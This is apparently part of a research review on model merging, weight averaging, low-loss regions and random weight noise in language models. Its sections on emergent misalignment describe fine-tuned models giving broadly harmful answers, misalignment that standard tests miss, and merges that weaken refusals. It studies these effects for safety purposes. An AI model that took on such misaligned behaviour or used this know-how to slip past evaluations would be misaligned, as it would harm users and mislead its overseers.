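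### Averaging separate runs from one starting point

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model many times with different settings, keep the best copy and discard the rest. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed that averaging the copies' weights could give a better model than keeping the best one, and they called the result a model soup. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) points out that soups help most when they combine many varied copies, which take a lot of computation to produce for a large model.

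Averaging only a few models can work too. *Limite 1B* (2026) trained three copies of one checkpoint of a language model with about a billion weights, using different data orders and learning rates. The model with their averaged weights scored 68.4% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, higher than any of the three copies or the starting checkpoint. *Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divided a fixed training budget among several such runs, averaged the best checkpoints within each run, and then averaged the resulting models. The final model beat the best average from a single longer run.

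In other cases the benefit is small or absent. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which covers a model that outputs decisions instead of text, averaging copies trained with different random seeds did not measurably improve accuracy on 743 test items. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) technical report describes a slight improvement from averaging copies of a multilingual model trained with different seeds after supervised fine-tuning, but none after preference tuning, which trains a model on comparisons between answers.

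Cohere also averages models with different skills. Separate teams train experts in areas such as code, safety and reasoning, all from one instruction-following model, and the company merges them in proportions that it chooses by trial and error. The shared starting point does not always keep the experts compatible. Some damage the others' skills when merged, and even small differences in formatting can cause this, so each team adds some data from the other areas to its expert's training data.

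### Why averaging works in a bowl

Suppose that near its lowest point θ* the loss is a quadratic bowl:

L(θ) = L* + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)

Here L* is the lowest loss and the matrix H describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Run i ends at θ* + δᵢ, where δᵢ is its error, so its excess loss is ½δᵢᵀHδᵢ. Let V be the expected value of this excess, the same for every run. The error of an average of n runs is the average of their errors, so its excess loss is

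(1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ½δᵢᵀHδⱼ

If the errors are independent and have mean zero, every term with i ≠ j has an expected value of zero. Each of the n terms with i = j has an expected value of V. The expected excess loss of the average is therefore nV/n² = V/n.

For example, take a single weight with H = 1 and let each run miss the optimum by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each run has an excess loss of 0.5. The average of two runs hits the optimum half the time and misses it by 1 otherwise, so its expected excess loss is 0.25.

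Even when the models' errors are not independent, the loss of an averaged model in a bowl is no higher than the mean loss of its members. For two models the difference is exactly (δ₁ − δ₂)ᵀH(δ₁ − δ₂)/8, which cannot be negative. If the bowl curves upwards in every direction, there is a gain whenever the models differ. The gain is larger when their errors point in somewhat opposite directions, which is when Li and colleagues suggest that merging works. The average can still do worse than its best member. If one run lands exactly on the optimum and the other misses by 1, the average has an excess loss of 0.125 and the better run has none.

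Real runs fall short of the 1/n rule because their errors are partly shared. Huang and colleagues separate out an offset common to all runs, which averaging cannot remove. Correlation has a similar effect. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ (weighted by curvature), the expected excess is V(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which never falls below ρV. With ρ = 0.5, averaging ten runs cuts the excess to 0.55V instead of 0.1V. Checkpoints from one run share the error caused by that run's data order and settings, which only averaging across runs can reduce.

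Two assumptions fail when a barrier separates the runs: the errors no longer centre on a single optimum, and the loss between the runs curves downwards instead of upwards. This is why averaging the two orderings of the swapped neurons gave a network that outputs 0 for every input.

Averaging can fail even when a continuous path of low loss connects the models. In the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x, the points (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) lie on a continuous curve of zero loss, but their average is (5.05, 5.05), which multiplies its input by about 25.5 and has a loss of about 300. Averaging is reliable only in a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A successful average is therefore stronger evidence of a shared region than a curved path is. Models pretrained separately generally need their symmetries aligned before averaging can work.

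### Knowledge as a region

Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) gave the clearest early statement of the region view in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*. They argued that fine-tuning a model on a dataset moves its weights into a particular region of weight space, and that any point in that region performs well on the dataset. They worked with RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 120 million weights, and 36 English text-classification datasets.

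They first tested whether the weights alone show what a model learned. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 12 varied datasets with 20 random seeds each, subtracted the original weights from each result and compared the directions of the changes. A clustering algorithm then sorted the models into 12 groups, which matched the datasets with 98% accuracy. (The paper counts 280 models, although 12 datasets with 20 seeds would make 240.) When they grouped the datasets by task (entailment, sentiment or topic), the accuracy was 90%. The clusters depended on the kind of data but not on the amount. Ordinary distance between the weights gave no clear clusters, so in this experiment the direction of the change from RoBERTa's original weights identifies the dataset.

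Gueta and colleagues next took five models fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and sampled five points from their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. Each sampled point had a lower loss on MNLI than every model fine-tuned on a different dataset, and in 88% of comparisons it also had a lower loss than a model fine-tuned on MNLI. Weighted averages of models for different entailment datasets beat the fine-tuned models in 96.7% of comparisons, and weighted averages of models for all 12 datasets did so in 90%. The last two figures use the average loss over several datasets, which favours a model that does fairly well on all of them over one that does very well on a single dataset. Five points are a very small sample of a hull, though the bowl calculation gives a reason to expect the rest to do well.

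Gueta and colleagues extended the lines between fine-tuned models past their ends and found that the loss rose quickly there. They concluded that the region has a flat base and steep cliffs, with the fine-tuned models near its edge. A quadratic bowl, which has no cliffs, would produce much of the same pattern. If two models with independent errors sit at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and each has expected excess loss V, then the expected excess loss at position α is (α² + (1 − α)²)V. This is V/2 at the midpoint and 5V at α = 2.

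Moving away from the centre in random directions gave similar results. Performance matched that of the fine-tuned models up to about their distance from the centre, then fell. Moving towards the point where all weights are zero caused no such drop, even at larger distances, and the paper does not explain why.

They also tried the centre as a starting point for training on a new dataset. For each of the 12 datasets, they averaged the models fine-tuned on the others, then trained only a small subset of the weights on the new one. The paper's abstract reports that starting from the centre gave an average gain of 3.06 points over starting from RoBERTa and did at least as well on 11 of the 12 datasets. But the detailed results show a gain of 4.03 points, from 61.5% to 65.5%, with better results on nine datasets, about equal results on two and worse results on one.

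The regions depend on the shared base model. Gueta and colleagues fine-tuned a second RoBERTa, which another group had pretrained separately, and found that the fine-tuned models clustered by base model regardless of dataset. They inferred that "there is not one unique basin or region for each ability, but many". For example, each base model has its own region for MNLI that fine-tuning can reach.

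The results also depend on newly fitted classification heads, the last layers that turn a network's internal representation of a text into a label. Before measuring any loss, Gueta and colleagues replaced each model's head with one trained on the target dataset. This let them compare models that had learned different sets of labels, but it makes the test much easier to pass. In the two-weight network, suppose a is the body and b is the head. For any non-zero a, fitting b = 1/a gives zero loss, so almost every value of a would count as a good model. The paper therefore shows only that a region of weights contains the information needed for a task, while a stored model must also use that information correctly.

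Tests on current generative models remove this second dependence. The studies of whole language models described above average the output layer along with the other weights instead of fitting a new one. Huang and colleagues also interpolated between branches of one base model and found a lower loss between them than at either end. The centre of the region can therefore do better than the edge without a new output layer, but these models still share a base. The best point within the region also depends on the skill being measured. *MergeMix* mixed four domain experts in varying proportions and found that different capabilities peaked at different mixtures.

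### What averaging does to behaviour outside the loss

An averaged model can be as accurate as the models it was made from and still make different decisions. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, two copies trained with different seeds disagreed on 9.5% of decisions, and the average of two copies differed from each of them on 5.2%. Where two copies disagree, the average can match at most one, so its mean difference from them must be at least 4.75%. The observed 5.2% is close to that minimum, so the average nearly always made the same decision as at least one of the copies, although its overall pattern of decisions matched neither.

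The bowl calculation suggests a rough rule that averaging should also preserve other behaviours the models share and weaken the quirks of any single model. Averaged reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, fit this pattern. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that they are harder for the chatbot to exploit than individual ones.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested the rule on an unwanted trait. They used models that had been fine-tuned on bad medical or risky financial advice and had also begun to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning was stored in adapters, which are small sets of weight changes added to a fixed base model. Merging the medical and financial adapters in equal parts preserved 95% of the broad misalignment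 in Qwen2.5-14B and 92% in Llama-3.1-8B. Merging the medical adapter with a harmless one of matched size preserved about 1%, although half would have remained if the misalignment had fallen in proportion to the medical adapter's share.

Merging in a harmless adapter reduced the narrow harm less than the broad misalignment. With 40% of the harmless adapter in the mixture, the Qwen model kept 10% of its misalignment on general questions but 37% of its bad medical behaviour. The gap was statistically clear in 22 of 28 comparisons and never reversed. Someone who checked the merged model only for broad misalignment could miss the harm it was trained to do. In another test, without size matching, mixing in 10% of one harmless adapter removed both kinds of harm. Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, so the pattern may differ when every weight changes.

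Their other experiment, on models that answer questions about another model's internal activity, shows a limit to averaging. A model trained on two tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time at extracting a secret word that the other model was hiding. Models trained on either task alone succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%. The best combination of the two separate weight changes accounted for only 37% of the squared size of the joint weight change, so most of the joint change lay in directions that merging could not produce.

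Whether safety training survives merging also depends on the size of each weight change. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful a medical prompt is and another to refuse harmful requests. The grader graded 77% of prompts correctly, and the refusal model refused 88% of attacks. Across four merging methods, the merged models still refused 81% to 85% of attacks but graded at most 12.9% of prompts correctly, worse than random guessing among the four grades. The two weight changes were almost at right angles, so they did not directly oppose each other, but the one for refusal was four to five times as large in every layer. Retraining the refusal model on much less data made its weight change smaller, but plain averaging still left grading accuracy at 10.5%, so size is probably only part of the explanation.

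Merging can also weaken refusals or restore them. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), moving two chat models back towards their base models lowered their scores on a test of toxic text to roughly the base models' level. Their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". Interpolation doesn't guarantee this, because a merged model could in principle keep the chat model's skill at following instructions but lose its refusals. Where fine-tuning for a task has weakened a chat model's refusals, *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports that averaging in the earlier weights reduced harmful answers in most categories, by amounts that varied with the method and the task.

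A merged model that refuses harmful prompts as often as before may not be as robust to attack. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models from three chat models, adding either a mathematics skill or weights from a version with its refusals removed. Adding the mathematics skill largely preserved refusals on a fixed set of harmful prompts in two of the chat models but weakened them in the third. Merged models that looked equally safe on those prompts differed widely in how well they resisted attackers who adapted their prompts to the model, often because of weaknesses already present in the original chat model. After merging the expert models for *Command A*, Cohere trains the result further on human preferences, partly to repair faults that the merge introduced, rather than relying on the merge to preserve safe behaviour.

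## Can models that fit the same data equally well behave differently?

A low-loss region depends on the data used to measure the loss, so two weight vectors inside it can give different outputs on other inputs. This is the main difficulty with treating a trained model as a region, because a region of low training loss could contain models that nobody would call the same.

For example, a small network that has to output 1 for a photograph of a cow and −1 for a camel might compute f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + b·x₂. Here x₁ is 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and x₂ is 1 for a background of grass and −1 for sand. In the training data every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so the loss is zero whenever a + b = 1. The weight vector (1, 0) uses only the shape and (0, 1) uses only the background, but both fit perfectly, as does every point on the straight line between them. For a cow on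 sand, (1, 0) outputs 1, (0, 1) outputs −1 and their midpoint outputs 0. Adding a photograph of a cow on sand to the training data would also require a − b = 1, and only (1, 0) would still fit.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, produced a similar effect in a small transformer. They trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, using a random half of the 9,409 possible sums. Its weights soon had low loss on that half but high loss on the other. The model got the other half right only much later, a delay known as grokking. They then changed only which sums were in each half, keeping a + b and b + a together. Accuracy on the unseen half stayed low across ten repetitions.

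Language models trained on the same data can also behave differently. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between models that differed only in their random seed. The models' output probabilities became more similar early in training, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models from separate pretraining runs on the same data differ noticeably in which harmful prompts they refuse, even after identical safety training.

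### Text classifiers with different strategies

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examines whether loss barriers reveal such differences. It compares 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, after fine-tuning on MNLI. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the data order and the classification head's starting weights.

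A model can do well on MNLI by checking whether two sentences share words instead of whether one follows from the other. Such a model correctly accepts that "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but it also accepts "The dog was scared by the cat", which doesn't follow. HANS, a diagnostic test, contains many pairs on which this shortcut fails. In the part that Juneja and colleagues used most, the second sentence never follows from the first, so a model that relies entirely on shared words scores 0% and random guessing scores 50%.

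When they interpolated between pairs of copies, some pairs had large barriers in MNLI loss. They measured the separation with the "convexity gap", the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, which fully counts a rise that follows a dip. A clustering algorithm sorted the copies into two groups using only these gaps. They repeated the procedure with 100 models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) and 48 that judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

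| Task and measure | Ordinary test: larger group | Ordinary test: smaller group | Diagnostic test: larger group | Diagnostic test: smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI result is the most convincing. The groups differ by half a percentage point on the ordinary test and by 20 points on the diagnostic one. The 12 models in the smaller group seem to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger group make more use of syntax. But the smaller group tends to do better on another part of HANS, which tests whether a model accepts any phrase from the first sentence as a conclusion. This is presumably because a model that ignores phrases cannot be misled by them.

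The other two tasks give weaker support. On QQP, the groups differ little on the ordinary test and only slightly more on the diagnostic test, which swaps words around to change the meaning. Juneja and colleagues concede that ordinary performance predicts the groups better on this task. On CoLA, the smaller group contains only one model.

Neuron order probably does not explain the barriers. The team tried to align the neurons within each attention head and found that the best match kept their original order. Longer training did not merge the groups. On QQP, models near the boundary moved towards the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre.

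The pattern depends on how the models were trained. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups. In BERT, training the classification head alone before the other weights largely removed the groups. A barrier is therefore a reason to look for a behavioural difference, but it doesn't show what the difference is or how much it matters.

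### Image classifiers with a planted cue

The strategies in these BERT models arose by chance, but Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) created the difference on purpose in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a 3×3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 photographs and used its position to indicate the correct class. A network could then find the class from the box, which is easier, or from the object. To see which cue a network used, they removed the box, moved it to a random position, or kept it and replaced the photograph. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same kinds of alteration leave their performance unchanged.

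Lubana and colleagues trained one network on photographs with boxes and another on photographs without them, then looked for low-loss paths between the two. Loss rose along the straight line between them, even after the researchers reordered the neurons. They easily found a curved low-loss path, although the models at its ends used different cues and responses to the altered photographs changed along it. Drawing on earlier theorems, they argue that a continuous low-loss path always exists between such models if the network has enough spare weights.

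Juneja and colleagues found the same for text. They easily joined BERT models from the two MNLI groups by curved paths of nearly constant MNLI loss. Along those paths, the loss on HANS, the diagnostic test, rose to a peak, so some models in between did worse on it than the good model at one end. On straight lines between two word-matching models, the HANS loss was lower in the middle than at the ends. Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can therefore vary even within a group that has no barriers.

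Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must use different cues if no straight line of low loss connects them, even after correcting for symmetries. They acknowledge that models connected by such a line can also use different cues. In the cow and camel network, for example, a line of zero loss connects a model that uses only shape to one that uses only background. Lubana and colleagues suspect that this happens when the two cues are about equally complex.

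They also tested whether fine-tuning would stop a network from relying on the box, using a network trained on CIFAR-10 data in which 60% of the photographs had one. They fine-tuned it on 2,500 photographs without boxes, once in the ordinary way and once with their own method, which adds two terms to the loss. The first term creates a barrier between the new weights and the old ones, and the second makes the network's internal representation of each class similar with and without the box.

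| Test photographs | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, different photograph | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two versions differ by less than two points on photographs without a box, the kind both trained on, and by 50 points when the box is in a random position. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so the ordinary version's 83.4% means it still follows the box and mostly ignores the object. Someone who tested only on photographs without boxes would have had no reason to prefer either version.

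Newer work on language models also links barrier-free straight lines to shared behaviour. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) interpolates between an adapter trained on a task in English and one trained on the same task in another language. When the task is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or answering questions about a text, the error in the other language has no barrier along the line, and the English adapter already works in that language. This link between the absence of a barrier and transfer across languages does not hold for mathematics.

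These results are evidence against defining a model as any low-loss region, because curved paths would put the word-matching BERT models and the syntax-using ones in the same region. A better definition requires a low-loss straight line between every pair of points in the region, though such a region can still contain models that behave differently. Defining a model as an exact weight vector avoids this problem, but it treats the 100 BERT copies as unrelated models and so leaves out a grouping that predicts their performance on HANS.

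### Broad and narrow misalignment

In the first known case of emergent misalignment, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash and advocating the eradication of humanity. The training data contain only one kind of bad answer, so a model could fit them by giving bad answers only in programming. Experts surveyed before the result came out failed to predict it.

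Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tried to train a chat model to give bad advice only on medical questions. After they fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not confine the bad advice to medicine. The model was still broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. At a ratio of one to twelve, the general misalignment had fallen to zero, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

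What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine. Their training minimised

L_med + λ·D

where L_med is the loss on the bad medical advice and D is the average KL divergence between the original chat model and the fine-tuned one on questions from other fields. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. So narrow solutions exist, and on medical questions this one behaves as badly as the broad one.

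The pairs of narrow and broad solutions came in three forms, all applied at layer 24 of a 48-layer model: a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of one column and one row, and a rank-32 adapter adds the sum of 32 such products.

They first compared the solutions' efficiency, meaning how well each achieved a low loss with a small change to the model. They multiplied Δ, the change fine-tuning made to the original model θ₀, by different numbers s and measured L_med at θ₀ + sΔ. When each change was scaled to the size that gave the lowest loss, the broad solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and typically needed a smaller change.

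Stability was the other comparison. They replaced the learned numbers x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, then x′ is too, so the formula turns the change in a new direction without making it larger. At ε = 0.6, for instance, 80% of the original x remains. At every noise level the loss on the medical data rose more for the narrow solution than for the broad one. On that measure, the broadly misaligned model has the wider basin, so choosing the solution that best withstands noise would have meant choosing the one with the worse behaviour.

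Soligo and colleagues also removed the penalty from a narrow solution and kept training on the medical data. Both the steering vector and the adapters returned to the broad solution. Adding the penalty to a broad solution eventually made it narrow, which did not surprise them because the penalty directly opposes the broad behaviour.

It is less clear why the broad solution fits better. One possible explanation is that a narrow model needs some internal check for whether a question is medical, and the usual loss heavily penalises rare failures of that check. Suppose the broad model always gives the next token of the bad advice a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is about 0.11. Suppose the narrow model gives it 0.95 in 95% of cases, but only 0.01 in the 5% where the check fails. Its average probability is still about 0.90, but its average loss is 0.28. However, language models are very good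 at recognising medical questions, so it isn't obvious why the check would fail.

Soligo and colleagues did not report the loss along any path, straight or curved, between the narrow and broad solutions, so we don't know whether a barrier separates them. The return to the broad solution is indirect evidence against a high barrier, at least on the medical data, because training usually moves downhill and it got from one solution to the other without help. If the loss stayed low along the way, a region defined by loss on the medical data would contain both a model that is harmful only on medical questions and one that is harmful on almost any subject. Adding the loss on other fields would distinguish the two models, just as adding a cow on sand did in the small network.

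### Misalignment that appears when the update grows

These experiments also suggest that testing a model's answers can miss something it learned. With a weaker penalty, some fine-tuned models gave 0% misaligned answers to the general questions and so looked narrow. But when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the same change, from θ₀ + Δ to θ₀ + sΔ with s above 1, broad misalignment appeared. They concluded that the models had learned the broad direction, but too weakly to affect their answers. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the change produced no broad misalignment, so enlarging an update does not always make a chatbot behave badly.

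A test can miss this. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer (the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a harmless one) are −10 + 3s, where s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 gives the trained weights. Harmful answers almost never occur at s = 0. At s = 1 their probability is about 0.09%, so a test that samples 400 answers has about a 70% chance of finding none, although fine-tuning has multiplied the odds by about 20. At s = 3 the probability is 27%. A second model whose log-odds stay at −10 for every s would almost always score 0% on the same test, both at s = 1 and at s = 3.

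A test at one point in weight space measures the model's behaviour there, but not how close the model is to behaving differently or in which direction the change lies. More samples would help in this example, since a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 0.09% becomes visible in tens of thousands of answers. Scaling up the update reveals the same tendency with far fewer answers. This does not show a fault in the trained weights themselves. Unless someone scales up the update, users talk to the model at s = 1, which passed the test.

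A score of zero can also depend on which questions the test contains. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, using 3,202 test items. They expressed each increase as a share of the largest possible increase. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Those fine-tuned on misaligned mathematics answers also averaged 0.00, but their deception score rose by 0.31. The weights were the same in both tests, so a better set of questions is enough to reveal the bad behaviour here, without looking at neighbouring weights.

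### Can ordinary training find a better solution?

If training loss left broad behaviour wide open, one might expect different training runs on the same harmful data to end with very different degrees of misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such differences. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, hoping that some runs would settle in a different minimum. The study covered 29 of these schedules, according to the workshop abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

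They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. On the usual set of 24 question prompts, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was 16 to 17 points out of 100. But 29 runs make 406 pairs, and the largest of many noisy differences will be big by chance. With 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest advantage fell to about two points. On that set, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84, so runs that fitted the bad advice better tended to be more misaligned.

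This is good evidence that changing the learning rate schedule does not lead to a better-behaved solution for this model and dataset, but weaker evidence about what solutions exist. Zhang and colleagues say in their slides that they may not have reached meaningfully different minima, in which case all the runs would be samples from one region. They also trained only adapters, so training all the weights might give a different result.

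The search does not rule out narrow solutions, because it changed the training schedule but not the objective, which Soligo and colleagues had to change to find theirs. Their narrow solution also had a higher training loss than the broad one, so it would probably not have qualified in a search for better alignment at similar or lower loss. Strictly speaking, the narrow and broad models do not fit the medical data equally well, and they belong to the same low-loss set only if the threshold is loose enough to include the narrow one. The box experiments offer a cleaner comparison, because the two fine-tuned versions were almost equally accurate on the kind of data they had trained on.

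### Doubts about the measurements

Some reported features of emergent misalignment have turned out to depend on details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced the original effect. In their initial experiments, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Forty safe examples seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and the model then stayed well-behaved through the second round of risky advice, as if it had entered a region it could not leave. When the team matched the lengths of the answers, the model became misaligned again in the second round, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

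It is also unclear whether there is one broad solution or several. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets share one direction of internal activity that produces general misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). In an Olmo model with 32 billion weights, the direction from bad medical advice closely matched the one from risky financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The medical direction's similarity to the direction from insecure code was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. The datasets that produced similar directions all consist of ordinary questions and advice, so the shared direction may partly reflect their format.

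The format of the training data also affected behaviour. When Li and colleagues kept the content but changed the format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as short computer functions, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. They could also predict which questions would get harmful answers from the fine-tuned model by measuring how close each question was to the training examples in the original model's internal activity. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Broad misalignment is therefore uneven, and a narrow solution may be one end of a range rather than a separate kind of model.

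Most of these studies use another language model to score the answers, and the scores are imperfect. In Li and colleagues' check of 200 answers, human and automatic scores correlated at about 0.6. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which changing the judge or threshold substantially changed the reported rate of bad behaviour for the same answers. Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and a confused answer may look like a malicious one. In Domingues and colleagues' own tests, the model with the largest rise in bad behaviour, Ministral-3-14B, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability.

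Models with the same misalignment rate can behave differently, much as models with the same loss can. Among the 104 fine-tuned models in that study, 1,317 pairs had identical rates on the usual eight questions. In 68% of those pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20, most often deception. The rate tracked how much a model had changed overall fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences may come from the random seed.

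## What happens to behaviour when the weights are changed at random?

Fine-tuning and merging move a model's weights in directions that depend on data. The direction of random noise doesn't, so adding noise can show what surrounds a trained weight vector in a typical direction. Two teams have tried this on several of the same language models and described the results in almost opposite terms. Chen and colleagues found the basin described earlier, in which noise hardly changes benchmark scores. The other team used similar noise levels and found a region full of models that beat the original at particular tasks.

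### A flat floor with steep sides

Chen and colleagues used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with eight billion weights. They drew each entry of a random direction δ from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and scored the model at θ + αδ for many values of α. Each weight then changes by a random amount with standard deviation α, so α corresponds to sigma. The four benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), HumanEval (programming) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a safe model should refuse).

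When its weights were moved along one random direction, Qwen2.5-7B kept its scores of 76% on MMLU and 84% on GSM8K up to a sigma of 0.0015. Its HumanEval score fell from 88% to 80% at 0.003, 74% at 0.004, 11% at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. Other random directions gave nearly identical results.

The claim that more than 90% of directions preserve Qwen2.5-7B's safety score comes from a separate test. Each random direction counts as a success if the AdvBench score stays exactly the same. The Clopper-Pearson bound then gives a lower limit on the true share of such directions. If all n trials succeed, the 99% limit is 0.005^(1/n), so 51 successes in a row would support a claim of 90%. Chen and colleagues took 100,000 samples, which puts the limit within about a quarter of a percentage point of the observed share. The limit was above 90% at a sigma of 0.01 and above 65% at 0.02. Because it applies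 to directions drawn at random, a few very harmful ones could still exist.

The noise levels in the paper look inconsistent. In the raw scores, Qwen2.5-7B's safety score stays at 100% only up to a sigma of 0.001, and by 0.006 the model solves no programming problems. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the same model keeps its safety score in most directions at 0.01. The paper also gives the noise level for a related guarantee about the average safety score as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. The flat region appears in too many models and benchmarks to be an error, but its absolute width is uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten.

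Comparisons within the paper are more reliable. Among six Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the smallest, with half a billion weights, had no clear flat region. The region was visible at seven billion weights and nearly twice as wide at 32 billion. Width also depended on the skill. In Llama and Qwen, the safety score withstood about as much noise as the MMLU score, while coding failed with less noise. In the Mistral model, safety was much more fragile than general knowledge. Easier benchmarks tended to have wider flat regions than harder ones. The pattern was similar in models that also take images, where reading text in a picture withstood more noise than reasoning about a chart.

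Width also depends on how the model was trained, and can differ greatly between models with similar loss. Chen and colleagues trained one small GPT-2 model in the usual way and another with fresh Gaussian noise added to its weights at every step. Tested without noise, the ordinary model had a slightly lower loss on web text, 3.05 against 3.11. With noise at a sigma of 0.035, its loss rose to 7.41, while the noise-trained model's rose only to 3.52.

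### Why scores stay flat while likelihood changes

An earlier study by Peng and colleagues found that performance declines gradually as noise is added to the weights. Chen and colleagues say their own results differ because Peng's group measured performance with probabilities instead of marking answers right or wrong.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and the correct one leads by 2 in output score, which the network converts into a probability. The correct answer then has probability 0.88, and the loss is 0.127. Noise in the weights shifts the lead by a Gaussian amount whose standard deviation, s, is proportional to the noise scale sigma. At s = 0.5, the average loss has already risen to 0.140, but the model has only a 0.003% chance of preferring the wrong answer. That chance rises to 2.3% at s = 1, where the average loss is about 0.18, and to 16% at s = 2.

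Adding random noise to a trained model's weights raises the loss immediately, roughly with the square of the noise's size. The model's answer rarely changes until the noise shifts the output scores by about as much as the top answer's lead over the runner-up, so accuracy stays nearly flat when the noise is small.

The steep sides suggest that most answers fail at about the same noise level. If the leads varied widely from question to question, the answers would fail one after another and the score would decline gradually. Presumably, beyond some point, the noise stops the model from writing coherently at all, so it gets every question wrong.

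Chen and colleagues argue that the floor is more than a threshold effect, because the model's wording changes within it. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, and nine copies with noise added to the weights at a sigma of 0.01, for a strategy to hack into a government database and steal information. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so any difference had to come from the weights. All the copies refused, but in different words. One declined without restating the request, and another offered advice on cybersecurity instead. The noise had changed which token was most probable at some points in the text, but the safety score stayed the same because a refusal can take many forms. This example used a single prompt, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

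### A neighbourhood of specialists

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for noisy copies that were better than the original. They added noise with a sigma of 0.001 to Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and scored each copy on several tasks. Their first measure is solution density, the probability that a random perturbation ε improves the score s by at least a margin m:

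δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

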